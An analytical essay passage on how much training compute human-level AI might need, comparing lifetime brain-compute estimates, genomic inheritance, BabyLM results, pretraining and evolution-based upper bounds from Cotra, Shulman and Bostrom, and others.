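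Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, made the most specific forecast of the three. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he estimated that a brain uses between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP over 30 years and observed that artificial networks trained with that much compute already had much but not all of human intelligence. He predicted that artificial general intelligence would need about as much training compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

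Cannell suggested that memory traffic might account for part of what was missing. He estimated that a brain also moves between 10^23 and 10^25 bytes in and out of memory over those years, or roughly one byte per operation, whereas a graphics processor (GPU) performs hundreds or thousands of operations for each byte it moves. On this view, an AI system could match a childhood in FLOP but fall far short of it in memory traffic.

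The evidence so far counts against his prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten, the compute available for training has grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, companies would have gone from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to more than the raw lifetime count in about two years. Yet in 2026, Astral Codex Ten wrote that nobody had invented artificial general intelligence. Compute on the scale of one upbringing was therefore not enough with the algorithms of those years. That supports Cotra's decision to consider higher estimates, but it does not rule out Byrnes's scenario, in which the missing ingredient is the algorithm.

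### The argument for a lower bound

People who use the lifetime count as a floor are making a stronger claim than any of these forecasters, and their argument needs four premises:

1. The brain's work is equivalent to at least 10^15 FLOP/s.
2. A person needs about 10^9 seconds of that work to acquire an adult's abilities, and all of it contributes.
3. Artificial learning gains no more ability from each operation than the brain does.
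4. An AI system has to learn at least as much as a child, with no better a start and no more help.

If all four are true, training a human-level system takes at least 10^24 FLOP. The effect of relaxing the first three is easy to calculate:

minimum training compute = r × t × f ÷ e

Here r is the brain's rate, t is the length of the upbringing in seconds, f is the share of the brain's operations that contribute to the abilities in question, and e is the efficiency of artificial learning relative to the brain's. Setting both f and e to 1 gives the figure of 10^24.

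Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain is not a minimum. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes called 10^14 FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound" on what a human-level system would need. By that figure, a single gaming GPU, the RTX 4090, would roughly match a person in computing power, and the lifetime count would fall to 10^23 FLOP, the amount DeepMind used for AlphaStar. Byrnes also argued there that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, so a computer could store what a person knows in far less space than the number of synapses suggests.

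A commenter on the post agreed that about 10^14 spikes cross the brain's synapses each second, but objected that only a few synapses are active at any moment. A GPU reaches its rated speed by processing whole blocks of numbers, including the inactive ones, so it might need many more operations to do the same work. This is a good reason to doubt that a gaming GPU could run a human-level mind. It is much weaker support for the floor, which has to hold for the most efficient method possible, including one that skips the inactive synapses.

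Brains regulate breathing, keep people upright and move their limbs, but a system that writes software doesn't need to do any of this. Correcting for the difference probably lowers the estimate only modestly. A brain also has to see, listen and plan in order to learn, just as an artificial network has to process each example before it can correct its errors, and forecasters include that processing in training compute. Only the work that a system without a body could skip should be subtracted. If that were half of the brain's operations, the floor would fall to 5 × 10^23, and if it were nine-tenths, the floor would fall to 10^23. Accounting for Byrnes's point about clever teenagers lowers the floor by another factor of two.

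**Better learning rules.** The premise about efficiency matters most, because nobody knows how wrong it could be. Cotra's evidence supports it for 2020. Training a model to do a task reliably took many more examples than teaching a person something similar, and engineers have usually done worse than nature in other fields. But these observations about past technology do not establish a limit. GPT-3 needed far more data than a person does but used fewer operations, although it was also much less capable.

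Engineers could also find a better learning method than the brain's. Natural selection had to find one that works in slow cells on about 20 watts, with signals that travel along physical fibres, while computers have different constraints. The standard method for training artificial networks calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and neuroscientists have not established that the brain does anything as precise. If engineers find a method that learns ten times as much from each operation, the floor drops to 10^23, and the biology does not rule out a further tenfold gain.

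The premise may also be getting weaker each year. If the annual tripling of algorithmic efficiency that Astral Codex Ten reported also applied to human-level AI, it would eliminate Cotra's thousandfold disadvantage a little over six years after 2020, making artificial learning about as efficient as a child's. The measured rate comes from models well below human level, so this calculation shows only that ordinary progress could close a gap of this size.

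Moderate errors in several premises can combine into a large one. If the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, an upbringing takes 16 years and a machine can skip half of the brain's operations, the minimum is about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, one-fortieth of the original figure, even with artificial learning no more efficient than the brain's. A tenfold gain in learning efficiency would lower it to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The calculation still assumes that the machine starts where a newborn does and has to work out for itself everything a child does.

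## What a child inherits and what a model takes from people

A newborn's brain already has a layout, some rules for learning and a few drives, such as hunger. The lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP leaves out the evolutionary search that produced these features. An AI model usually starts from random numbers, but its developers can give it trillions of words of other people's writing. The lack of an inherited starting point strengthens the argument that a model needs at least 10^24 FLOP, although access to so much human writing weakens it.

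### What a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). Each pair is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome can hold about 8 × 10^8 bytes. Rounding to three billion pairs gives 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, the figure used in the genome variant of the network method. Those bytes encode the rest of the body as well as the brain.

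Storing one bit for each of the human brain's 10^14 or more synapses would take at least 15,000 times the genome's capacity, and listing which neurons each synapse connects would take far more. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimated that the wiring of the cortex alone would need at least 10^15 bits, 100,000 to a million times what the genome can hold. The nematode's genome, by contrast, could store a table of every possible connection among the animal's 302 neurons, which takes about 90,000 bits, some 2,000 times over.

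Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning, and that animals learn fast because their brains are highly structured at birth. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives examples of abilities that seem to need no learning, such as newly hatched turtles heading for the sea and human fetuses recognising face-like shapes.

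Genes can achieve this by specifying rules instead of connections. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires a grid of any size. Growing nerve fibres find their targets by following chemical markers on the surfaces of other cells. The cortex repeats similar columns of cells, so one set of instructions can build many of them. Evolution can also duplicate a useful module and adapt the copy to a new behaviour, as *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) points out. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a generative model, a compressed description that development expands with some randomness, so the same genome can give somewhat different results. Simple rules like these explain repeated structure better than they explain specialised knowledge. Shuvaev and colleagues noted that nobody has shown how such rules would encode a spider's ability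 to build a web or a rat's fear of the smell of foxes.

A genome can also specify how an animal learns and what it wants. When young rats first leave the nest, cells in the hippocampus begin to form a map of their surroundings. Rats are born with the tendency to make such maps but learn each map's content from experience. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, discussed drives in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling* (2025). He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution had hard-coded part of people's sense of whether things are going well, which lets them learn before the final result arrives. One case recalled from memory is weak evidence, but a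 signal as simple as an emotion would fit easily into a genome.

### Compressing a network's starting wiring

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested how much of a trained network's ability survives such a bottleneck. They trained an ordinary artificial network on a task, then trained a much smaller "genomic" network to predict the strength of each connection from binary labels for the two neurons it joined. They rebuilt the large network from these predictions, trained it a little more, refitted the genomic network and repeated the cycle. Then they measured how well a rebuilt network performed before any further training.

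| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random connections gets about 10 per cent right on either task. The method also worked on a video game, BeamRider, where a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well from the start as a fully trained one. The human cortex would need far more compression, 100,000-fold or more. Larger networks may compress further, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label. The length of the label sets the smallest possible size for a genomic network, but nobody knows whether one so small could preserve a complex skill.

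The compressed networks started ahead but did not learn faster. On the photographs, a rebuilt network improved at the same rate as a randomly started network that had reached the same score. This is evidence against the idea that inherited structure speeds up learning, at least when that structure consists of connection strengths. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed only those and did not change the learning rule.

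An inheritance can also help with a new task if the task is similar enough. A network already trained on the photographs learned to read house numbers in one pass through the training data instead of about 20. The compressed version did equally well with 1/92 as many numbers carried over. But when the experimenters transferred only the last two layers, the network learned more slowly than from a random start. A network that inherited its wiring from the digits task also took somewhat longer to learn to classify clothes than one that inherited nothing.

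Finding the good start took computation. For the digits, the cycle ran 500 times, each time on a sixth of the training data, which adds up to about 83 full passes. Training the same network once from random connections takes about 20. Counting only the descendant's own training would leave out those 83 passes, just as the lifetime sum leaves out evolution. The four-to-one ratio does not apply to biology, because the experimenters used an efficient training method for both loops and let each generation pass on what it had learned, which animals cannot do through their genes.

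### A child's words and a model's

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on as much language as a child gets, limits training data to 100 million words. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). At three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times the BabyLM limit.

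A common reply is that children also see, hear and touch the world, so words are a small part of what they learn from. If each of the million or so fibres leaving an eye carries ten bits a second, a child who is awake for 14 hours a day receives about 460 terabytes through both eyes in ten years. Llama 3's training text, at four bytes a token, comes to about 60 terabytes, so by this measure the child receives more data than the model.

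The raw volume of visual data exaggerates the child's advantage, though, because one second of vision is nearly the same as the next. Sutskever recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having spent most of his time in his parents' house and seen little variety. Children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so vision cannot be essential to human-level intelligence, although it may explain much of how sighted children learn what words refer to.

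### Training on a child's share of words

BabyLM gives the most direct evidence on what a machine can learn from so little language. Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded from its first round that models can learn robust grammatical generalisations from a human-sized dataset, although the methods that worked were not plausible accounts of how children learn. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39 per cent of the first round's text was developmentally plausible, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia.

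The organisers have since improved the mixture. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard corpus with 29 million words of speech to children and 26 million from children's stories. Most of the rest came from film subtitles, an encyclopedia in simple English and recorded conversations. Entrants could use other text if they kept to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. They could also train on the same text repeatedly, up to a total of a billion words in the larger tracks.

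The tests included choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, tracking which objects were in which boxes and putting made-up words into the past tense. The winners included a diffusion model, which generates text by a different procedure from ordinary language models, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each word. In the 10-million-word track, some entries beat the baselines, which included the previous year's winning design. Many teams tried presenting easier material first, as parents and schools do, but changes to the network or the training objective worked better.

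*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) found that, across English, French and German, training models on the language adults use with children did not consistently help them learn syntax better than training on Wikipedia text.

The BabyLM models also lack in-context learning, an important ability of large language models to pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues hoped to test the small models this way, but found that the limited data did not let the ability develop robustly. They cited earlier work suggesting that the circuits behind it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A child who has heard far fewer words can follow instructions for an unfamiliar game.

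Adding pictures has not closed the gap. The third round's image track allowed half the words to come from captions, accompanied by 2.9 million images. No entry had beaten the track's baselines the year before, and models that combine images and text remained hard to train. But captioned photographs are a poor substitute for years of moving around and handling things, so the result is weak evidence about how much children gain from their senses. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced the fourth round, which kept the limit of 100 million words and added a track for languages other than English.

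These models use very little compute as well as little data. One baseline had about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the lifetime count. A child therefore does far more computation per word heard than these models do, which may explain some of the child's efficiency with data. Consistent with this, entrants in 2024 got better scores by training on the same text more times, but in the third round, compute and performance were not completely correlated. BabyLM tests what models can learn from a child's supply of words with very little compute, so we cannot infer from its results what 10^24 FLOP would achieve with the same supply.

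### Learning from human text and from larger models

A model's training text includes mathematics, science and practical advice that took people thousands of years to work out. Children inherit some of this too, through parents, schools and books, and the lifetime sum already includes the time they spend learning it. But a model can read more than a child and can copy directly from other models.

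Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel about an early project there in which researchers tried to do without this help. He worked on programs that learned to use web pages by moving a mouse and pressing keys. They started with almost no knowledge and succeeded so rarely that they had little to learn from. He thought the approach would have used enormous amounts of compute without succeeding. Developers now train such programs on top of language models, which already have useful representations from human text. This is one engineer's account rather than a controlled comparison, but it suggests that human text can greatly reduce trial and error.

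Smaller models can also learn from larger ones. A BabyLM track introduced in 2025 let a small model learn from an outside model with up to eight billion parameters. In the organisers' version, the small model continued a passage, the larger model corrected the result for grammar, coherence and relevance, and the small model trained on the correction. One of the winning entries used a related method based on rewards. However, scores in this track were generally lower than in the track where models learned from text alone.

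The rules barred entrants from using the teacher's parameters, its internal activity or the probabilities it assigned to words, and the pupil could receive no more than 100 million words from outside. Without those restrictions, a developer could copy the teacher's parameters and have an equally capable model with no training. A lower bound on training compute therefore makes sense only for the first human-level system, and the total has to include the training of any artificial teacher that system learned from.

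### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. If it replaces both evolution and childhood learning, we should not expect it to take as little compute as childhood learning alone. Several prominent researchers disagree about how far this comparison holds.

Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to give a model a starting point for further learning. He did not think engineers could repeat evolution itself. He gave the example of a zebra that runs after its mother minutes after birth, an ability that must be largely innate. He thought pretraining gives a model both factual knowledge and a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods, and that models might work better with less of the knowledge.

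Patel objected that evolution had to pass everything through three gigabytes of DNA. He argued that evolution therefore gives people an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives models the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that there must be some "miraculous compression" in the biological case. Three gigabytes is the genome's size at one byte per letter, and efficient storage takes about a quarter of that. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, nearly 200 times as much as the efficiently stored genome. Pretraining can store a huge number of facts, so it depends less on a compact method of learning.

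In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive placed pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning. He reasoned that models begin with random parameters, while a brain begins with its regions already connected to its inputs and outputs. He accepted that models need far more data than people and called this a puzzle, but guessed that it would not matter in practice. He said that trained models learn well from material in a long prompt.

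Sutskever saw some resemblance between pretraining and both childhood and evolution, but did not think pretraining had a human counterpart. He thought a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but understands what they know more deeply, after a tiny fraction of the data. He accepted that evolution could explain human skill in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but probably not in mathematics and programming, which are too recent. He inferred that people have a better way of learning. He later clarified that larger models would keep improving, but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

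His inference is reasonable, but a better way of learning is also inherited, because genes have to build the brain that does the learning. People may also learn mathematics with abilities that evolved for judging space or quantity. The compute needed to replace what models lack depends on what people inherit. Researchers would need to discover a compact algorithm only once and could then use it in every training run, but each new model might have to learn a large collection of specific expectations about the world, unless it could copy them from an earlier one. Sutskever also suggested that neurons may do more computation than people think, which would increase the estimate of lifetime compute.

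Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, rejected the idea that imitating text gives a useful start. He argued in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that knowledge has to be something a learner can check against what happens, which a model trained to imitate people cannot do. He expected programs that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. Patel answered that models built on text had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after further training on problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a matter of calculation, while facts about the physical world have to come from experience. If Sutton is right, human text saves less compute than it appears to. He has since co-founded Oak Lab to build programs that learn from experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich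 Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the company is aiming for a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts.

### Two opposite effects on the lower bound

Both kinds of inheritance fit into one sum:

minimum training compute = L + h − k

L is the minimum compute from the lifetime method, after any corrections for the brain's rate and the efficiency of learning. A machine needs extra compute, h, to make up for what a child has at birth, but it saves compute, k, through help that no child receives. 10^24 remains a lower bound only if h is at least k.

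Nobody has measured either quantity for a human-level system. In the house-number experiment, a transferred start reduced training by a factor of 20, which gives some idea of how large k could be. The same reduction in a childhood's worth of learning would lower the bound from 10^24 to 5 × 10^22 FLOP, before adding anything for h. Reading about a subject may help less, because the two image tasks had a lot in common, or more, because text can give a model conclusions it would otherwise have to reach by experiment.

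Engineers can keep h low for the parts of a child's inheritance that they understand. Convolutional networks, for example, build in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image, so a model does not have to learn this from data. Engineers have to search for the parts they do not understand, and evolution is the only search known to have found a human starting point. The genome's small size does not make the search short, just as a ten-digit code is short but may take ten billion attempts to guess.

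## Counting the computation in evolution

Cotra estimated the size of the evolutionary search by multiplying the time since nervous systems first appeared by the computation that all of them together perform each second. Almost every animal has neurons, so she dated the first neurons to when animals split off from other complex organisms, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

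For the rate, she used nematodes, which are tiny but extraordinarily common. An online compilation of wild animal numbers put their population between 10^20 and 10^22. With 10^21 worms at 10^4 FLOP/s each, the second quantity is:

10^21 × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

The seven billion people in her calculation come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much. However, the human population was far smaller for most of its history, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. Cotra therefore used the worms' rate for the whole period:

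10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

She had spent less time on this estimate than on any of the others, and she expected that more research could easily improve it.

It is also unclear which animals' computation to count. Cotra defined the total as the work of all animal brains, but she also called the 10^21 worm-like animals our average ancestors, although living nematodes are only distant relatives. Shulman and Bostrom noted that humans, octopuses and nematodes last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, so for nearly the whole period the human line consisted of other, much rarer animals. Before farming, there were fewer than 10^7 people, who together performed under 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the worms' total. Counting only human ancestors would give a smaller figure, but counting all animals is safer for an upper bound because rivals, prey and parasites also shaped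 the human line.

### Which animals to count

The total is proportional to the population. Cotra's range for the number of nematodes gives 10^40 to 10^42 FLOP, so a better count within that range would change the middle estimate of 10^41 by a factor of ten at most.

Insects could make a bigger difference. Shulman and Bostrom took their figure of 10^19 insects from a 1952 publication. A honeybee has almost a million neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, they assumed every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which gives a total of 10^24. Cotra's nematodes, with 302 neurons each, have about 3 × 10^23 in total.

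Converting the insects' neurons into FLOP/s requires a rate per neuron. Cotra's estimates imply about 33 FLOP/s per neuron for the worm and about 10,000 for the human brain, because a human neuron has far more synapses. The rate for an insect neuron is probably between the two.

| Animals counted | Number alive | FLOP/s per animal | FLOP over 10^16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes, low count | 10^20 | 10^4 | 10^40 |
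| Nematodes, central count | 10^21 | 10^4 | 10^41 |
| Nematodes, high count | 10^22 | 10^4 | 10^42 |
| Insects with 3,000 neurons, at the worm's rate | 10^19 | 10^5 | 10^40 |
| Insects with 100,000 neurons, at the worm's rate | 10^19 | 3 × 10^6 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Insects with 100,000 neurons, at the human rate | 10^19 | 10^9 | 10^44 |

Insects could therefore add anything from a tenth of Cotra's total to a thousand times as much. The top figure is probably too high, since most insects have smaller brains than fruit flies and insects evolved long after the first animals. The result varies about 300-fold depending on the computation rate assumed for each neuron, so learning how much an insect neuron computes would help more than a new count of insects.

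### Replaying evolution in one year

Shulman and Bostrom multiplied their insect total by ten to cover birds, mammals, reptiles and small crustaceans, which gave 10^25 neurons. They then asked how fast a machine would have to be to simulate that many neurons over a billion years of evolution in a single year. Such a machine has to run a billion times faster than life:

machine speed = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron

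The total is that speed multiplied by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year. At the rates for their four neuron models, this gives:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Machine speed in FLOP/s | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartment | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

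Shulman and Bostrom gave a range of speeds from 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Their own inputs support the upper end, but the lower end should be 10^34. A figure of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a single operation every 17 minutes.

The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of steady progress in chips would not be enough. They assumed that ordinary computers take 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, which is about 15 orders of magnitude in a century. At that rate, the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s would grow to 10^31 FLOP/s, which just reaches the low end they printed but is a thousand times less than the corrected low end.

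Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is below the whole corrected range. The simple neuron model gives a total about 3,000 times hers because it uses roughly 30 times as many neurons, 30 times as many operations per neuron and three times as many seconds.

### Counting sunlight instead of animals

Another way to estimate the total is to start from the energy available to life. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe a calculation by the AI researcher Ege Erdil, who treated the Earth as a computer with an energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, about that of deep space, Landauer's limit allows roughly 10^47 bit erasures a year with this energy. Erdil then made four deductions:

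- Two orders of magnitude, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin and each erasure there takes a hundred times as much energy.
- Two to three, because evolution probably needed 100 to 1,000 erasures for each FLOP.
- Four to five, because real physical systems use far more energy than the limit requires.
- Two to three, because most of the sunlight contributes nothing to evolution.

Together these deductions remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, leaving 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil chose 10^36, which gives 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Cotra's own estimate is 10^41, though some summaries of her report give it as 10^45. Only the starting point of Erdil's calculation comes from physics. The deductions are rough guesses, so his total could be anywhere from 10^43 to 10^46.

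Ahuja and Schmidt looked for a tighter limit by replacing Landauer's principle with the efficiency of a human. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. A whole body uses about five times as much power, so it gets about 10^13. They argued that the average joule of sunlight supports less computation than a joule used by a human, since 23 per cent of solar energy goes straight back into space and the atmosphere absorbs another 29 per cent. Using human efficiency should therefore overstate the true total. They reported upper limits of 6 × 10^40 FLOP from the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 from the body's. Their best guesses were far lower, at 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37.

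However, these upper limits do not follow from the assumptions just described. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules, which at the brain's efficiency would be enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times their limit. Their spreadsheet must therefore discount nearly all of the sunlight or assume a much slower brain, and their report does not explain how. Without a good reason for either, the energy available to life does not rule out totals well above 10^41.

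Ahuja and Schmidt posted the work as an unpolished draft after two months of part-time research, and they warned that converting sunlight into FLOP might be fundamentally flawed. The method is more useful as a check on other estimates. At the brain's efficiency, Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s would take 2 × 10^11 watts, less than two millionths of the sunlight in Erdil's estimate, so the energy supply doesn't rule out her figure, or even one thousands of times larger.

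### From a count to an upper bound

All these counts estimate the computation that nervous systems did or could have done. They are upper bounds on training compute only if engineers can search at least as well as natural selection did, and if evolution was not lucky to produce human intelligence. In the simplest such search, engineers would fill a simulated world with small neural networks, copy the most successful ones with random changes, and repeat until a network matched human intelligence.

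Cotra was 90 per cent confident that 10^41 FLOP would be enough, assuming that engineers had whatever data and environments the training required. She could understand someone being only 75 per cent confident, but did not see how anyone would defend 50 per cent or less.

Her confidence came partly from machine learning models that had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than animals needed to evolve those abilities. AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than the world's nematodes perform in a second. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons.

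This is good evidence that engineers can beat evolution at particular skills. It is weaker evidence about the ability to learn new skills from little experience, which Cotra thought evolution had improved over hundreds of millions of generations. She had not yet seen machine learning reproduce that ability on tasks that take a person more than a few minutes to learn.

She also argued that 10^41 FLOP leaves a lot of room for error. That is enough to train a model that runs at 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand times the brain's rate, on as much data as existing trends suggest it would need. Few experts have considered a training run near this size, so Cotra doubted that any of them could be confident it would fail. But a lack of good reasons to expect failure is not evidence of success, and evolution provides such evidence only if the engineers' search resembles it in the ways that mattered.

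### Simulating the world as well as the animals

The most obvious difference is that evolution took place in a real environment. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra's sum includes no computation for simulating an animal's surroundings. He argued that a program has to simulate them too, because what neurons do depends on what the animal senses.

He suggested two existing simulations for comparison. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the video game Minecraft needs hardware that can perform about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a detailed simulation of the atmosphere ran on a machine rated at about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Running them for 10^16 seconds would take about 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP respectively, which are negligible next to 10^41.

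But those totals are for one copy of each simulation, and one game of Minecraft could not hold 10^21 animals. If engineers doubled the computation in Cotra's estimate and spent the extra 10^25 FLOP/s on the environment, each 10 m by 10 m plot of the Earth's surface (about 5 × 10^14 square metres in total) would get 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, enough for four games of Minecraft. Divided among the worms instead, the same 10^25 FLOP/s would give each one only 10^4 FLOP/s for its surroundings. If each worm's surroundings needed as much computation as a game of Minecraft, the environment would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, nearly eight orders of magnitude more than the nervous systems.

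The forum post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* takes the objection further. Counting the brain's operations makes sense for a child's learning, because learning changes the brain, but evolution changes DNA. A neuron's activity matters to evolution only through its effect on survival and reproduction, as does the activity of the heart or the gut. The post therefore proposes simulating living things and their environment atom by atom. It allows 10^28 atoms for each of 10^10 people, multiplies by a million to cover everything else, and assumes one operation per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds, these inputs give 10^60 FLOP, although the post reports 10^70.

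Ahuja and Schmidt pointed out that one operation per atom is almost certainly too few, because each atom affects the others around it, and that the factor of a million is arbitrary. More importantly, nobody has shown that a simulation has to include every atom. But the post is right that counting only neurons is a choice. Including more of the natural world makes the upper limit more likely to hold, but also much higher.

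Shulman and Bostrom doubted that closely copying nature would create the best environment for evolving intelligence. Programs already learn in very simple worlds, such as games or systems for proving theorems. Engineers could design tests that reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight, and a good test might take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain over its lifetime. They also considered using robots in the real world, which would avoid the need to simulate physics, but estimated that repeating the important steps in evolution might take millions of years.

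Simple worlds would probably be enough for much of what people want from AI. But the argument from evolution was attractive partly because human intelligence did evolve on Earth. Nobody has evolved anything close to it in a game, so the claim that a game would be enough is a forecast about engineering.

Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this problem when they tried to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligence. Limiting its detail to what human senses can perceive would leave out microbes, which influenced human evolution. A smaller world would hold fewer animals and so produce fewer mutations. Skipping long periods when little seemed to change might remove something important. They gave up after about 15 hours, partly because they would no longer have been estimating what evolution had needed.

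### What engineers could skip

On the other hand, natural selection was an inefficient way to produce intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom listed many ways engineers could do better. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. In a dangerous environment, an animal might die before it benefited from its ability to learn. Much of the selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, including those involved in the continuing contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it does not use the effects of one mutation to predict those of similar ones.

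Cotra added that natural populations were probably much larger than necessary. The number of worms depends on how many the soil can support, and nothing adjusts it to save computation. Luck also affects which animals survive, while engineers can test an ability directly and repeat the test. If, for these two reasons, engineers could use a thousandth of the population, her total would fall to 10^38 FLOP.

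Nobody knows how much all the improvements would save together. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and that they had no good basis for choosing. These savings would reduce Cotra's total to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. One human brain does about 10^16 FLOP in ten seconds, so a saving of 25 orders of magnitude is not credible for her count. It is less implausible for the multicompartment model, where it would leave about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

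The sum is an upper bound as long as these savings are larger than the computation it leaves out, so they don't need to be estimated precisely. Savings of five orders of magnitude would easily cover an environment that takes about as much computation as the animals' brains. They would not cover a game of Minecraft for every worm, but savings of ten orders of magnitude would. Engineers would have to save 19 orders of magnitude to bring an atom-by-atom simulation from 10^60 FLOP down to 10^41.

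Cotra's sum leaves out some of evolution's waste, so avoiding that waste cannot reduce her total. Shulman and Bostrom noted that engineers can run their machines on electricity and do not have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. Much of that chemistry evolved before there were any neurons, and Cotra did not count this work.

The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn thought modern training methods were so much better than evolutionary ones that Cotra's forecast should give the evolution estimate a weight of 3 per cent instead of 10. This is a reason to expect the true requirement to be well below 10^41, but it doesn't make 10^41 less suitable as a ceiling. Cotra had considered lowering her central estimate for similar reasons, but left it alone partly because she might have undercounted evolution's computation. For example, she had ignored the evolution of whatever came before true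 neurons. For early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might also have taken more computation than simulating the nervous system.

### The space of possible brains

A search can succeed only if the set of designs it covers contains a solution. In a review of Cotra's report, Jennifer Lin argued that rerunning evolution would require a set of possible designs similar to the one natural selection explored, and a body with senses and limbs to connect each design to its environment. She was more concerned about the set of designs, because nobody knows how to specify it. She did not think simulating the environment would hold up progress, because virtual reality was already well developed.

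Lin thought this set was much larger than the range of 2020 algorithms. Brains have a more complicated pattern of connections than artificial networks, with signals running backwards as well as forwards. Their activity also seems to follow more complicated rules from moment to moment, and their structure can change during an animal's life. If a feature like these is necessary and the engineers' networks cannot have it, the search will fail however long it runs.

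She proposed estimating the size of the space and then calculating how much compute different methods would need to search it. The compute needed to check every design would be an upper bound. But the number of possible genomes as long as the human one is hopelessly large, with about 1.8 billion digits. Shulman and Bostrom cited a very rough estimate by Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Evolution therefore tried almost none of the possible genomes. It succeeded because small changes to a working genome quite often produce another working animal, sometimes a slightly better one.

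The ceiling therefore depends on how engineers represent their designs and how many they test. Baum argued that the organisation of the genome appeared before nervous systems and was an important invention, because it makes useful changes easier to find. Engineers could copy nature's representation by simulating how DNA builds a brain, but they would then have to simulate the detailed biology that Cotra's sum leaves out. Or they could use artificial networks, which take much less computation, and hope that the range of possible networks includes human-level minds that small improvements can reach.

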